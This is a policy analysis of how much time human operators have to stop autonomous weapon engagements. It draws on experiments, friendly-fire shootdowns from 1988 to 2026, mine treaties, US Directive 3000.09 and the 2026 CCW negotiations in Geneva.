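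Suppose a system examines 1,000 objects and labels 500 as targets and 500 as harmless. The operator follows 90% of the labels in each group and overrules the rest, so the weapon attacks 450 objects labelled as targets and 50 labelled as harmless. It attacks half of all objects, so H(Z) is one bit. Once the observer knows an object's label, they can correctly guess whether the weapon attacks it 90% of the time, which leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The operator's responsibility is therefore 47%. If the operator followed 99% of the labels, it would be 8%.

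The model does not include time, but the same formula can show the effect of late commands. If the operator tries to overrule 10% of the labels and half of these commands arrive too late, the outcome follows the label in 95% of cases. The operator's responsibility then falls from 47% to 29%, although their judgement is unchanged.

Douer and Meyer conclude that a person's responsibility is often low even when the system assigns them major functions, and that policies of keeping a human in the loop can therefore mislead. This warning is useful, but low responsibility does not always indicate a problem. If the system mislabels 1% of the objects in each group and the operator corrects every mistake, the operator's responsibility is 8%, and no misidentification leads to a wrongful attack. An operator who ignored the labels and decided by coin toss would have 100% responsibility. The measure shows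 how much influence the operator has but not whether they use it well, so a test report should also give the error rates.

The model also shows why frequent agreement with a machine does not prove automation bias. A rational operator should require less evidence before attacking if a reliable system has labelled the object a target. To find out whether operators trust the system too much, an experimenter has to compare how often they agree with it to how often it is right.

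Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful for weapons. It assumes stable conditions, an operator who knows how reliable the system is, and separate sources of information, such as a camera for the person and a radar for the machine. If both depend on the same radar track, the operator will tend to make the same mistakes as the system. The model also distinguishes human-authorised from human-supervised engagements only by whether the operator has to act or can remain passive, so it leaves out what happens when the operator runs out of time.

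### Differences between a laboratory and a weapon crew

Most of the people in these experiments were young, and many were students. Zhang and colleagues had age data for 119 takeover experiments, and in 46% of them the participants' average age was 30 or less. A trained crew may do better. In the 2017 experiment, people who drove more often were more accurate about positions and speeds. Unlike people watching a new clip, a crew that has been following the same aircraft for ten minutes also doesn't have to build its understanding from nothing.

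Other differences make the laboratory results too optimistic. Participants in the clip experiments had no other task, and before each scene they were either looking at a cross on the screen or waiting for the next clip. An operator at the end of a long watch may be tired or looking elsewhere when an alert appears.

Mistakes and hazards are also much more frequent in experiments than in service. More than half of the clips in the 2020 experiment contained a hazard. In Bryant and Smith's simulation, a friend and an enemy followed each path, so the volunteers learned that many of the figures were friends. Like inserted errors in a weapon test, this high frequency probably kept people more alert than they would be in service.

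The participants were not under fire, and Bryant and Smith expect that stress, weather and other conditions that are hard to simulate would weaken or otherwise change many of the effects they found. The instructions to participants probably affected the results too. In earlier pilot studies, volunteers had been so worried about shooting friends that they became overly cautious, so the researchers told the new volunteers that the enemies planned to attack an orphanage and that stopping them was crucial. A different story might have led to fewer shots at friends and more missed enemies. Crews in a weapon test therefore need the same orders they would receive in service.

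The experiments are also too small to establish a high percentile of response time. The 2020 study collected 512 responses to hazards, 16 from each person. With the modest similarity between one person's responses assumed earlier (an r of 0.1), these count as about 205 independent trials. A claim about the slowest 1% needs 299, so the study would be too small even if its participants had been trained operators at a real console.

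## What real engagements show about time and human intervention

Inquiries into mistaken shootdowns show how trained crews act when they believe they are under attack. The crews in the cases below generally had more time than the 20 seconds of the longest clip in the driving experiments, and one had almost four minutes, but they still fired at friendly or civilian aircraft. Most of them were mistaken about what they were shooting at.

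### The Tornado over Kuwait

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry.

The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their radar picked up the Tornado, which had just begun its descent. The Tornado's flight path matched their computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. These criteria were very broad because they had to cover the many types available worldwide. The display showed a missile coming straight at the battery, the crew got no reply to their electronic request for identification, and they fired in self-defence.

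The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a simpler identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. Those codes might not have helped, since a power failure could have disabled both modes.

FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the battery was in "autonomous mode", a term the inquiry used as Army doctrine does, for a unit with limited contact with headquarters. The term does not mean that the computer fired by itself. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so the crew could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had no wider picture of the airspace, and the inquiry thought one would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado. The summary records that the crew launched the missile, but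 not whether they had set the system to automatic or manual.

According to the inquiry, the crew had "about one minute" to decide. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the group that proposes a five-second minimum, gives "less than ten seconds from target detection to kinetic contact". The two figures can't both be right, because the time from detection to impact includes both the crew's decision and the missile's flight. Ten seconds is also hard to reconcile with the aircraft's height of about 5.5 km. At an assumed average speed of 1,000 m/s, a missile would need more than five seconds just to climb that far, which would leave less than five for tracking, classification, the identification request and the decision. The inquiry's figure is much more credible, because its investigators had witness statements from both countries and the aircraft's data recorder.

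ARI argues that the operator was nominally in control but in practice "functioned as a witness", but a crew with a minute could have done more than watch. The inquiry found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that this crew had not practised identifying false alarms. It also found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

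A compulsory delay might therefore have saved the aircraft even if the crew had noticed nothing, because the evidence was about to change. But a real anti-radiation missile would have come closer during the delay. The summary does not state how much of the minute the crew used or how long they would have had to wait.

The American investigation was less critical of the crew. It attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found that the crew had followed the rules without negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed the rules themselves among eight contributory factors.

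### The F/A-18 over Iraq

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). According to the official summary quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the command centre "had to quickly launch" an interceptor and ordered the targeted battery to launch status. The quoted passage gives no timing more specific than "quickly", and the summary does not explain the misidentification.

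Two matching reports are reassuring only if they rest on separate evidence. CBS-11 News (2004) found evidence that friendly aircraft showed up on Patriot radars as incoming missiles. If both batteries had the same fault, the second report did not confirm the first, and the command centre would have had little reason to doubt either one even with another minute. Checking with a different kind of source, such as the controllers who knew where the Navy's aircraft were, would have been more useful.

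The operating mode may have mattered more than the time available. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre writes that the command centre ordered the battery to make its launchers ready but never ordered it to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The official wording suggests instead that the staff meant to launch. If Scharre is right, the staff expected to decide separately whether to fire, and a clearer display of the mode would have helped them more than a longer window.

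### Two airliners

The US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first became aware of the aircraft as a possible threat.

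The crew had labelled the aircraft an Iranian F-14 fighter and told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. The ship's recordings showed that it was climbing. The captain had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but waited until the aircraft was about half as far away, and in that time he received more false reports. The captain of the Sides, a nearby frigate, judged that the aircraft was not a threat.

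The investigators suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted how the crew read their data. The ship's large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitudes. An operator who did this carefully could have found the mistake well within the time available. More time alone would probably not have helped, because the captain had no reason to think the reports were wrong.

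An Iranian air defence unit near Tehran had less time on 8 January 2020, when it shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 and killed 176 people. Iran had fired missiles at US bases in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. According to Iran's accident investigators, the unit had moved and its crew had not realigned the radar correctly, so the bearings it showed were off by more than 100 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from the airport but appeared to be approaching the city from another direction. The operator tried to report the target to the command centre, but the message did not get through. He fired less than a minute after detecting the target, and fired a second missile about 30 seconds later.

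Under the unit's procedures, an operator who could not reach the command centre was not allowed to fire, but nothing in the equipment enforced this rule. With more time, the operator might have restored contact with the centre, which could have identified the flight. A launcher that required a code from the command centre would have guarded against this mistake more reliably, but it could also have left the unit unable to fire during a real attack. This account relies heavily on Iran, whose forces fired the missiles. A Canadian government team that reviewed the case in 2021 found no evidence of premeditation, but criticised Iran's explanation as incomplete.

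### USS Gettysburg

In December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired at two US F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthi movement in Yemen. The two people in the first jet ejected just before a missile hit it, and a second missile narrowly missed the other jet. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* points out that the Gettysburg had much better sensors and data networks than the Vincennes.

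The Navy's investigation concluded that people across the group of ships had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the incident, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). Lack of time had seemed a plausible explanation a year before the investigation's release, when Fortune (2024) noted that Houthi attacks had sometimes given sailors "just seconds" to decide.

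The people who made the decision did not have a clear view of the information that was available. Air Force Times (2025) reports that Link 16, the data network that shares the positions of friendly ships and aircraft, had failed for about three hours that evening. The ship's system for identifying friendly aircraft was also faulty, and a new shift had taken over without knowing this, according to The Washington Times (2025). TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the shots so that its helicopter could land, and that the radar aircraft overhead had problems. Observers on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. When two more appeared, the observers labelled them "unknown".

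The crew's belief that the identification system worked made this much worse, because the lack of a friendly reply then looked like evidence of a missile. If they had known about the fault, they would have learned almost nothing from it. A warning on the display that the system had failed could have prevented the mistake, even if the crew had no more time to decide.

Several people could have intervened. The captain's team could have questioned his decision, a practice the Navy calls "forceful backup". At 11:25 p.m., according to the investigation, the strike group's lawyer noticed signs that a supposed missile was a friendly aircraft, and somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The cruiser fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26. The battle watch captain could have ordered a halt but did not do so for almost five minutes. The investigation found that the admiral in charge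 should have stopped the second shot. TWZ reports that the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

The two shots therefore raise different timing problems. The crew had information before the first shot that could have exposed the error, but did not put it together. Before the second, people had a much clearer cue but less than two minutes to act on it. Almost five minutes passed without an order, which was far too long. The ship also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire. This was a successful intervention if someone realised the mistake in time, but the press accounts do not explain why the crew held fire.

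The verdict that there was enough time deserves some caution. The investigators knew the outcome and could pick out the few relevant facts from hours of radio traffic and radar tracks, while the crew had to find them during an attack. The group had also had little chance to practise, as the Gettysburg had operated with the other ships on only seven of the 45 days before the incident. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions poor training, backup and cohesion in its short summary but not the faulty equipment. According to TWZ, the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis system, which suggests that the equipment was a large part of the problem.

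### Stopping a missile in flight

The Gettysburg may have successfully aborted its second missile, but the accounts conflict. A few days after the incident, Fox News reported that the Navy was investigating whether the ship had switched off the missile's guidance. The Washington Times later wrote that the missile "deactivated before impact", without saying how. The jet's crew said they used their afterburners to escape, saw the missile's motor burn out and felt the aircraft shake as the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them.

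Missiles of this type coast for part of their flight, so a burnt-out motor is not evidence of an abort. The missile may have missed. If the ship did cut the guidance, the Navy could publish the times to help other crews judge whether they can rely on such a late correction.

To abort, the crew would have had to hear that the target was friendly, believe it, find the right missile and send the command within 16 seconds, assuming the missile flew 16 km at an average of 1,000 m/s. A crew that had practised this could do it, but someone who first had to work out who was shooting at whom would almost certainly be too late.

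A test in June 2017 gives better evidence that a command can destroy an interceptor in flight. According to CSIS's *Sailor Error Responsible for Failed Intercept Test*, a sailor wrongly marked a ballistic missile target as friendly, and the SM-3 interceptor destroyed itself. The Gettysburg fired a different missile, the SM-2. Such a command is also risky, because in a real attack the same mistake would have let the ballistic missile through.

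### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

The crews in the shootdowns believed that something was flying towards them or their city, a pressure that analysts who prepare airstrikes usually don't face. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham of the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, a system that, according to six unnamed intelligence officers, marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. Officers often checked only that the target was a man. The sources also said officers knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

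The Israeli military denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that its analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal and military criteria. That requirement does not show how long the checks took in practice, and the accounts of a few unnamed officers cover only some of them. Time-stamped review records could show how long the checks took across the military.

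If the officers' account is accurate, the short review resulted from choices about staffing and the pace of strikes. Reviewing 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Ten minutes each would take about 6,170 hours, which 20 analysts working eight-hour shifts could complete in 39 days. A slower review would have delayed strikes, and some targets would have moved in the meantime, but an army can choose to accept that.

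More time would help only if analysts used it to examine the evidence. An analyst who checks only whether the target is a man will approve a male civilian as readily after 10 minutes as after 20 seconds. For the review to catch the system's errors, which reportedly occur in 10% of cases, the military would have to show analysts why the system had marked someone and let them reject the target without a penalty.

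### Drones that finish the attack themselves

In Ukrainian "last mile" systems, the time an operator has to intervene depends on the radio link. The operator typically flies the drone by video, marks a target and lets the software steer towards it. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law advertises a module that guides a drone over roughly the last 500 metres, which takes about 20 seconds at an assumed speed of 25 m/s.

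An operator with a working link and a cancel command could use most of those 20 seconds to correct a mistake. If the link fails right after the operator marks the target, the operator can no longer intervene, even if the software then switches to a similar vehicle nearby.

The makers' descriptions of how the guidance works are more credible than their success rates. Soldiers can see whether a drone continues after losing its link, and Russian engineers can examine the ones that crash. Success rates are harder to check because they depend on the jamming, the pilots and which flights the maker counts. In a 2025 report for the think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar wrote that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. This is a plausible estimate of the military benefit, since jamming defeats so many ordinary drones, but it doesn't include how often a drone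 hit the wrong object or an operator cancelled an attack in time. A buyer who cares about human control should ask for those two figures and the number of flights behind them.

### Which cases lacked time

The table sorts the cases by what went wrong and whether more time alone would have prevented it.

| Case | Time available | Main problem | Would more time alone have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
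| Vincennes, 1988 | About 3 minutes 40 seconds | Wrong information, although correct data were on board | Probably not |
| Tornado, 2003 | About one minute | Wrong information, and a crew trained to fire early | Probably, if the crew had waited |
| F/A-18, 2003 | No figure | Wrong information, and perhaps confusion about the mode | Unclear |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Less than a minute | Wrong information and a failed link | Perhaps, if the operator had restored contact |
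| Gettysburg, first shot | Enough, according to the Navy | Available information that the crew did not use | Probably not |
| Gettysburg, second shot | Less than two minutes | No order to stop | Perhaps, but others responded very slowly |
| Gaza, reported reviews | About 20 seconds by choice | Superficial checks, which the military disputes | Only with a better check |
| Ukrainian drone after losing its link | None | No way to send a command | No, unless the link returned |

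In none of the shootdowns is it clear that a person recognised the mistake but ran out of time to stop it. This supports the earlier calculation, in which reducing wrong acceptances prevented more harm than lengthening the window. However, forces have mostly kept the fastest automatic weapons away from civilians, so these cases do not show that short windows are safe. If a force used such weapons more widely, lack of time could be the main problem in many more cases.

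The categories also overlap, because a crew with wrong information may need several minutes to discover the error. A window that is long enough when the display is correct can be much too short when it is faulty. The required response time should therefore be based on tests that include faulty equipment and misleading reports.

### Why nobody can calculate a success rate

Suppose 100 weapons select friendly aircraft and supervisors stop 95 of the attacks. The public hears about five shootdowns. It would also hear about five if only five weapons made this mistake and supervisors stopped none of the attacks. The inquiries could look the same in both cases, even though the supervisors' success rate is 95% in the first and zero in the second.

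The Patriot's record in 2003 has a similar gap. Nobody has published how often crews rejected a false missile track, so the record doesn't show how well they corrected the system. A US spokesperson told Arms Control Today that Patriots had destroyed nine Iraqi ballistic missiles (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*). They also destroyed two friendly jets, the Tornado and the F/A-18, which were 18% of the 11 objects they are known to have destroyed. The risk to each friendly aircraft was lower than that, because coalition aircraft flew many missions within range of Patriots without harm.

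Near misses become public mostly by accident. Business Insider reports that a German warship mistakenly targeted a US drone in February 2024 and that its missiles failed to reach the drone because of a technical fault in the ship's radar. The drone's survival is therefore not evidence that human supervision worked.

Even when an aircraft is lost, official timelines can take years to appear or never appear. The *Twenty-First Report* of the British Parliament's Public Accounts Committee states that the Tornado inquiry took 12 months. An inquiry into friendly fire on a Royal Marines landing craft in 2003 was complete by that December, but the ministry published the report 26 months later.

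The largest known friendly-fire loss of aircraft in 2026 is too poorly documented to show how long operators had to intervene. On 2 March, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters during the war with Iran, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. The statement places the loss shortly after 7 a.m. in Kuwait but gives no times for detection, identification or launch. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that the Congressional Research Service also lists the jets as friendly-fire losses, which confirms the cause but not the timing.

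NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* relays a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot fired at all three F-15s, although "air defences" might suggest a ground-based missile battery. Air Data News describes this account as a preliminary assessment. If it is correct, the case concerns a pilot's decision and is weak evidence about autonomous weapons. It may still show whether anyone had time to intervene after the first of the three shots.

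Armed forces could make this evidence much more useful by publishing totals for all engagements that someone stopped, including how many of the targets turned out to be friendly or civilian and how much time remained. They could withhold locations, dates and weapon settings. An enemy could still learn something from the totals, so a force might prefer to give them to an independent reviewer, who could calculate how often supervision works without publishing the response times.

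## Time limits in treaties and military policy

Treaties limit how long some mines can remain active to a fixed number of hours or days. For newer autonomous weapons, US policy and the drafts that governments have discussed in Geneva refer to time but set no numerical limit.

### Mines that have to switch themselves off

During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid mines that drifted into shipping lanes and kept sinking neutral vessels after the fighting ended. Governments responded with Hague Convention VIII of 1907, which forbids drifting contact mines unless they become harmless "one hour at most after the person who laid them ceases to control them". An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo once it has missed its target.

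The hour starts when the crew loses control of the mine, not when the mine enters the water. A crew could hold a mine on a line for three hours, then cut the line and leave the mine active for a fourth. The rule is an early form of lost-link behaviour, because the weapon has to disarm itself soon after the crew loses control of it. The rule also limits the area at risk. If the current were two knots, for example, a mine would drift two nautical miles before it became harmless.

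The one-hour limit does not protect a ship that hits the mine within that hour. A contact mine explodes when a hull touches it, so it "selects" its target only when the explosion can no longer be stopped, and T_E is practically zero. If a fishing boat hits the mine after ten minutes, the boat sinks and the navy that laid the mine has complied with the limit.

The 1996 Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons sets longer periods for landmines. Other protocols to the convention cover incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). The strictest limits apply to anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance, and to hand-laid ones outside marked and guarded areas. At most 10% of these mines, once activated, may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days of emplacement. Each mine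 also needs a backup, such as a battery that runs flat, so that "no more than one in one thousand activated mines" still works after 120 days.

If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines, the limits allow up to 1,000 to remain after 30 days and up to ten to still work after 120 days. If 10% of the self-destruct mechanisms fail, the backup must work in at least 99% of the remaining mines to meet the second limit. The designers therefore have to avoid faults that could disable both mechanisms at once.

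The protocol sets another time limit for mines that throw fragments in one direction, like the American Claymore. Soldiers may use them without fences and warning signs for at most 72 hours, if the mines are close to the unit that placed them and soldiers monitor the area to keep civilians out. This rule combines a time limit with human supervision, but the soldiers watch the surroundings, not the mine's operation. They have to intervene before a civilian sets off the mine, for example by stopping a farmer 100 metres away, because nobody can stop the mine after that.

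| Weapon | Clock starts | Deadline | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting contact mine | The layer loses control of it | 1 hour | None stated |
| Anchored contact mine | It breaks loose | Immediately | None stated |
| Scattered anti-personnel mine, self-destruction | Emplacement | 30 days | 10% |
| The same mine, with its backup | Emplacement | 120 days | 0.1% |
| Directional mine without a fence | The unguarded use begins | 72 hours | None stated |

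For landmines, governments agreed on a deadline, a permitted failure rate and a backup, which are also parts of the model requirement described earlier. This was easier than setting limits for autonomous engagements, because a laboratory can leave thousands of mines in a climate chamber and count how many still work after 120 days. The result doesn't depend on how tired an operator is or how fast an enemy missile flies.

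Both treaties also gave armed forces time to replace old stock. In 1907, states without suitable mines only had to convert theirs "as soon as possible". The 1996 protocol allowed states to postpone the self-destruction rules for existing mines by up to nine years. Even where those rules apply, a mine that can stay active for 30 days can still injure a family that returns to its fields after a week. The 1997 Ottawa Convention avoids this problem by banning anti-personnel mines altogether for its member states.

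### The timeframe clause in US policy

Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomous weapons, does not apply to mines. Its first version, from 2012, required weapons to complete engagements "in a timeframe consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that could not do so had to end the engagement or "seek additional human operator input" before continuing.

In 2023, the Department of Defense changed this clause to require the weapon to stay within a geographic area and other operational constraints as well as the timeframe. The weapon also has to "obtain" the operator's input instead of merely seeking it, so a munition that gets no answer has to stop. Under the older wording, a manufacturer could have argued that a munition complied if it sent a request, received no answer and carried on.

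The clause mainly limits how long a weapon can operate, so it doesn't protect against one that attacks too quickly. Suppose a commander gives a munition 30 minutes to find a radar. If it finds nothing in that time, it has to end its search or get a new instruction. But if it mistakes a weather radar for a military one after two minutes and strikes it three seconds later, it has still met the time limit.

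The directive comes closer to addressing intervention where it repeats the department's ethical principles for AI, which include the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The officials responsible for turning these principles into testable requirements could specify how soon a stop command must take effect and how often an operator must succeed in stopping the system, without changing the directive. But the principle covers only unintended behaviour, and a weapon that fires at an airliner because the airliner matches its target criteria is arguably behaving as its designers intended.

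The review process could also miss a change in how long the operator has to intervene. A modified weapon needs new senior approval if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those in the approved version. A faster processor that cuts the time between target selection and launch from 20 seconds to ten might not require new approval under these criteria, even though an operator who needs 15 seconds to intervene could no longer prevent the launch.

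Presidential memorandum NSPM-11 of 5 June 2026 ordered a revision of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. A revision could change any of these clauses, so a weapons programme should check which version is in force before relying on the 2023 text.

### The exemption for attacks that arrive too fast

The directive normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three again before the armed forces field it. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that select "materiel targets" in local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that arrive very quickly or in large numbers. The exemption covers the defence of staffed bases and of crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles.

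The exemption makes sense for a gun like Phalanx, because a delay in firing could kill the crew. It removes only the senior review, so the ordinary rules on testing, human judgement and the timeframe of engagements still apply. The department's guidance must also require programmes to document why a weapon qualifies.

The weapons with the lightest review leave their operators the least time. In the mistaken shootdowns over Kuwait in 2003 and the Red Sea in 2024, aircraft were taken for missiles. People decided to fire in the Red Sea, and apparently over Kuwait too, so a stricter review of the automation might not have prevented either shootdown. But it could have required tests with misleading tracks and failed identification equipment, which were central to both.

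The word "materiel" excludes weapons that target people directly. The 2012 version also excluded them, in different wording. The word gives less protection to people inside an object. An airliner, for example, is materiel in the ordinary sense, so a weapon that mistook one for an attacking aircraft would still be targeting materiel.

To qualify for the exemption, the weapon must also be operator-supervised, which under the directive means that someone can stop it before unacceptable damage occurs. Under a strict reading, the ship described earlier would not qualify, because its operator needs eight seconds to intervene and has only four. A looser reading would allow one wrong shot if the operator could prevent a second. The directive does not specify how many wrong shots are acceptable. Even one is too many if the target is an airliner, though one fired at a drifting decoy may be harmless.

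The 2023 version widened the exemption to include networked defence, in which the weapon can be some distance from the base it protects. A better-placed weapon can intercept earlier, although the longer connection may add to the system delay.

It also now covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels on deployment, which is harder to justify. In the earlier comparison of casualties, firing at an uncertain object could be worthwhile because it might save the ship's crew. An uncrewed boat has no crew to save, so unless its loss would endanger people elsewhere, even a small chance of hitting an airliner would make firing the worse choice. When only a boat is at risk, a force can let its operator take longer, so a lack of time is a weak reason for an exemption.

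### The draft rules in Geneva

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade. In 2023, their expert group concluded that states should limit the targets, duration and scope of a weapon's operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. Since 2024, the group has worked on "elements of an instrument", which could later become a treaty, a political declaration or something else.

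The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025 by the expert group GGE on LAWS, contains the most detailed version of the idea. Under it, states should keep a weapon's effects predictable and under control, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements the weapon can carry out autonomously. The draft gives no figure for any of these limits.

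A single time limit would be hard to choose. Over an empty stretch of sea, a commander may be able to predict what a weapon will find for the next six hours, while beside a road with refugees on it, ten minutes may be too long. The draft instead counts a period as short enough if the people responsible can still anticipate the weapon's effects. This test suits different weapons and places, but an outsider who learns that a munition searched for 40 minutes can't tell whether it complied without knowing what the commander knew at launch.

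The draft also prohibits using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. In principle, this would forbid a search that lasts too long for its surroundings, even though the clause on duration only lists measures that states "should" take.

Under another measure, states should ensure that the weapon can be deactivated "in a timely manner and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. If "and/or" is read as "and", the clause requires both a command that a person can send and a mechanism that works without one, but if it is read as "or", either is enough. Under the second reading, a munition with no radio link that disarms itself after an hour would comply, and so would a contact mine of the kind that the 1907 convention permits.

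The word "timely" is also not defined relative to any event. A command that switches off a minefield two days before villagers return is timely, but a command to a diving munition must arrive while the munition can still turn away, perhaps within 17 seconds of selecting its target. A manufacturer could demonstrate that its weapon shuts down within a minute of a command and call this timely, even if most of the weapon's attacks take less than 20 seconds.

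Allowing "or" makes sense because requiring a working stop command for every weapon would rule out those that nobody can recall after launch, including homing torpedoes and missiles that navies have used for decades. A commander can limit the target, area and duration of these weapons before launch but can't do much afterwards. But the same wording also allows designers to leave out a communications link when they could have included one.

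The draft also recommends understandable displays, training, realistic simulations and measures against automation bias. As the earlier risk example suggests, these measures might prevent more harm than a stricter deactivation clause, but none of them requires a test team to time the operator's response.

### What changed before the agreement

The draft report that the chair circulated in July 2026 listed four measures for human judgement and control. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called them practical guidance and urged states to keep all of the detail. But the chair had removed a restriction to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars, and the ICRC wanted it restored.

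A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers and become protected again when they get off, whereas a tank usually remains a military object all day. Suppose a commander authorizes a munition to search for a bus for an hour, and the soldiers get off after ten minutes. For the other 50 minutes, the munition is searching for a civilian object, and its camera may not detect the change. A commander who can't rule this out would need to set a much shorter time limit for buses than for tanks, or require a person to check the bus just before the attack.

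The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to the chair's account in a United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed. The disarmament office lists the adopted text as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, separately from the July and September drafts (UNODA, 2026).

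The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another machine-made transcript, records the chair saying on 3 September that one measure essentially repeated the 2023 report, with a clarification to make it operational. This may have been the duration clause, since the 2023 report included limits on duration. If so, the clause was still in the draft a day before the agreement.

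The text changed again within a day. On 4 September, Türkiye commented on a measure about mission parameters, which in the December draft would have stopped a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention (United Nations transcript). The following week, France included limits on such changes in its list of elements missing from the agreed report. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, and Panama regretted the loss of some guidance on how to apply human control in practice.

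Other delegations were more satisfied. The chair said the report still specifies how people exercise control and judgement, Italy mentioned measures that put these ideas into practice, and the US welcomed the paragraphs on the human role. The United Nations record therefore suggests that some practical measures were kept and others were dropped. It does not show whether the limits on duration and number of engagements, or the deactivation clause, were kept. Anyone citing the December draft as agreed policy would first need to compare those two clauses word for word with the final report.

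According to a post from the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, the report does little more than restate existing law, though the post's title credits the UN with buying time for the world to understand these weapons. This criticism is consistent with the complaints from Austria and Panama. Existing law requires attackers to take feasible precautions, which may include a time limit, but it does not prescribe one for autonomous weapons.

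### Which weapons the agreement covers

The chair told delegates on 4 September that the group's definition of these weapons depends on what a system "is capable of", not on its main purpose (United Nations transcript). An air defence gun that can select targets and fire by itself would therefore seem to fall within the definition even while an operator watches it, and adding a stop button would not exempt it from the rules.

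A weapon may fall outside the definition if people have chosen a specific group of targets, such as a formation they have identified. A munition sent after any tank it can find stays within the definition, because the munition selects which tank to attack. This distinction is reasonable at launch but can become less so over time. Suppose an officer identifies five trucks in a convoy and launches a munition at them. Twenty minutes later, two trucks have left and an ambulance has joined. If the munition recognises the convoy only by its size and position, it could hit the ambulance. The officer's original choice would still exclude the weapon from rules on duration, even though a time limit is especially important in this case.

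Türkiye recorded two further reservations. It does not regard the references to human control as new legal standards, and it does not accept that they require constant direct control over every phase of a weapon's use. The first reservation is hard to reconcile with the structure of the text. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* describes how the drafters had moved human judgement and control from the part on existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The second reservation is compatible with a duration limit, which a commander can set and then leave alone, but not with a rule that someone must be able to stop every attack.

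Russia argued that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. Under this approach, a navy could decide that its operators need three seconds to intervene, or no time at all, without having to justify the figure to anyone else.

### Two more years of talks

The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, Anews reports. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible.

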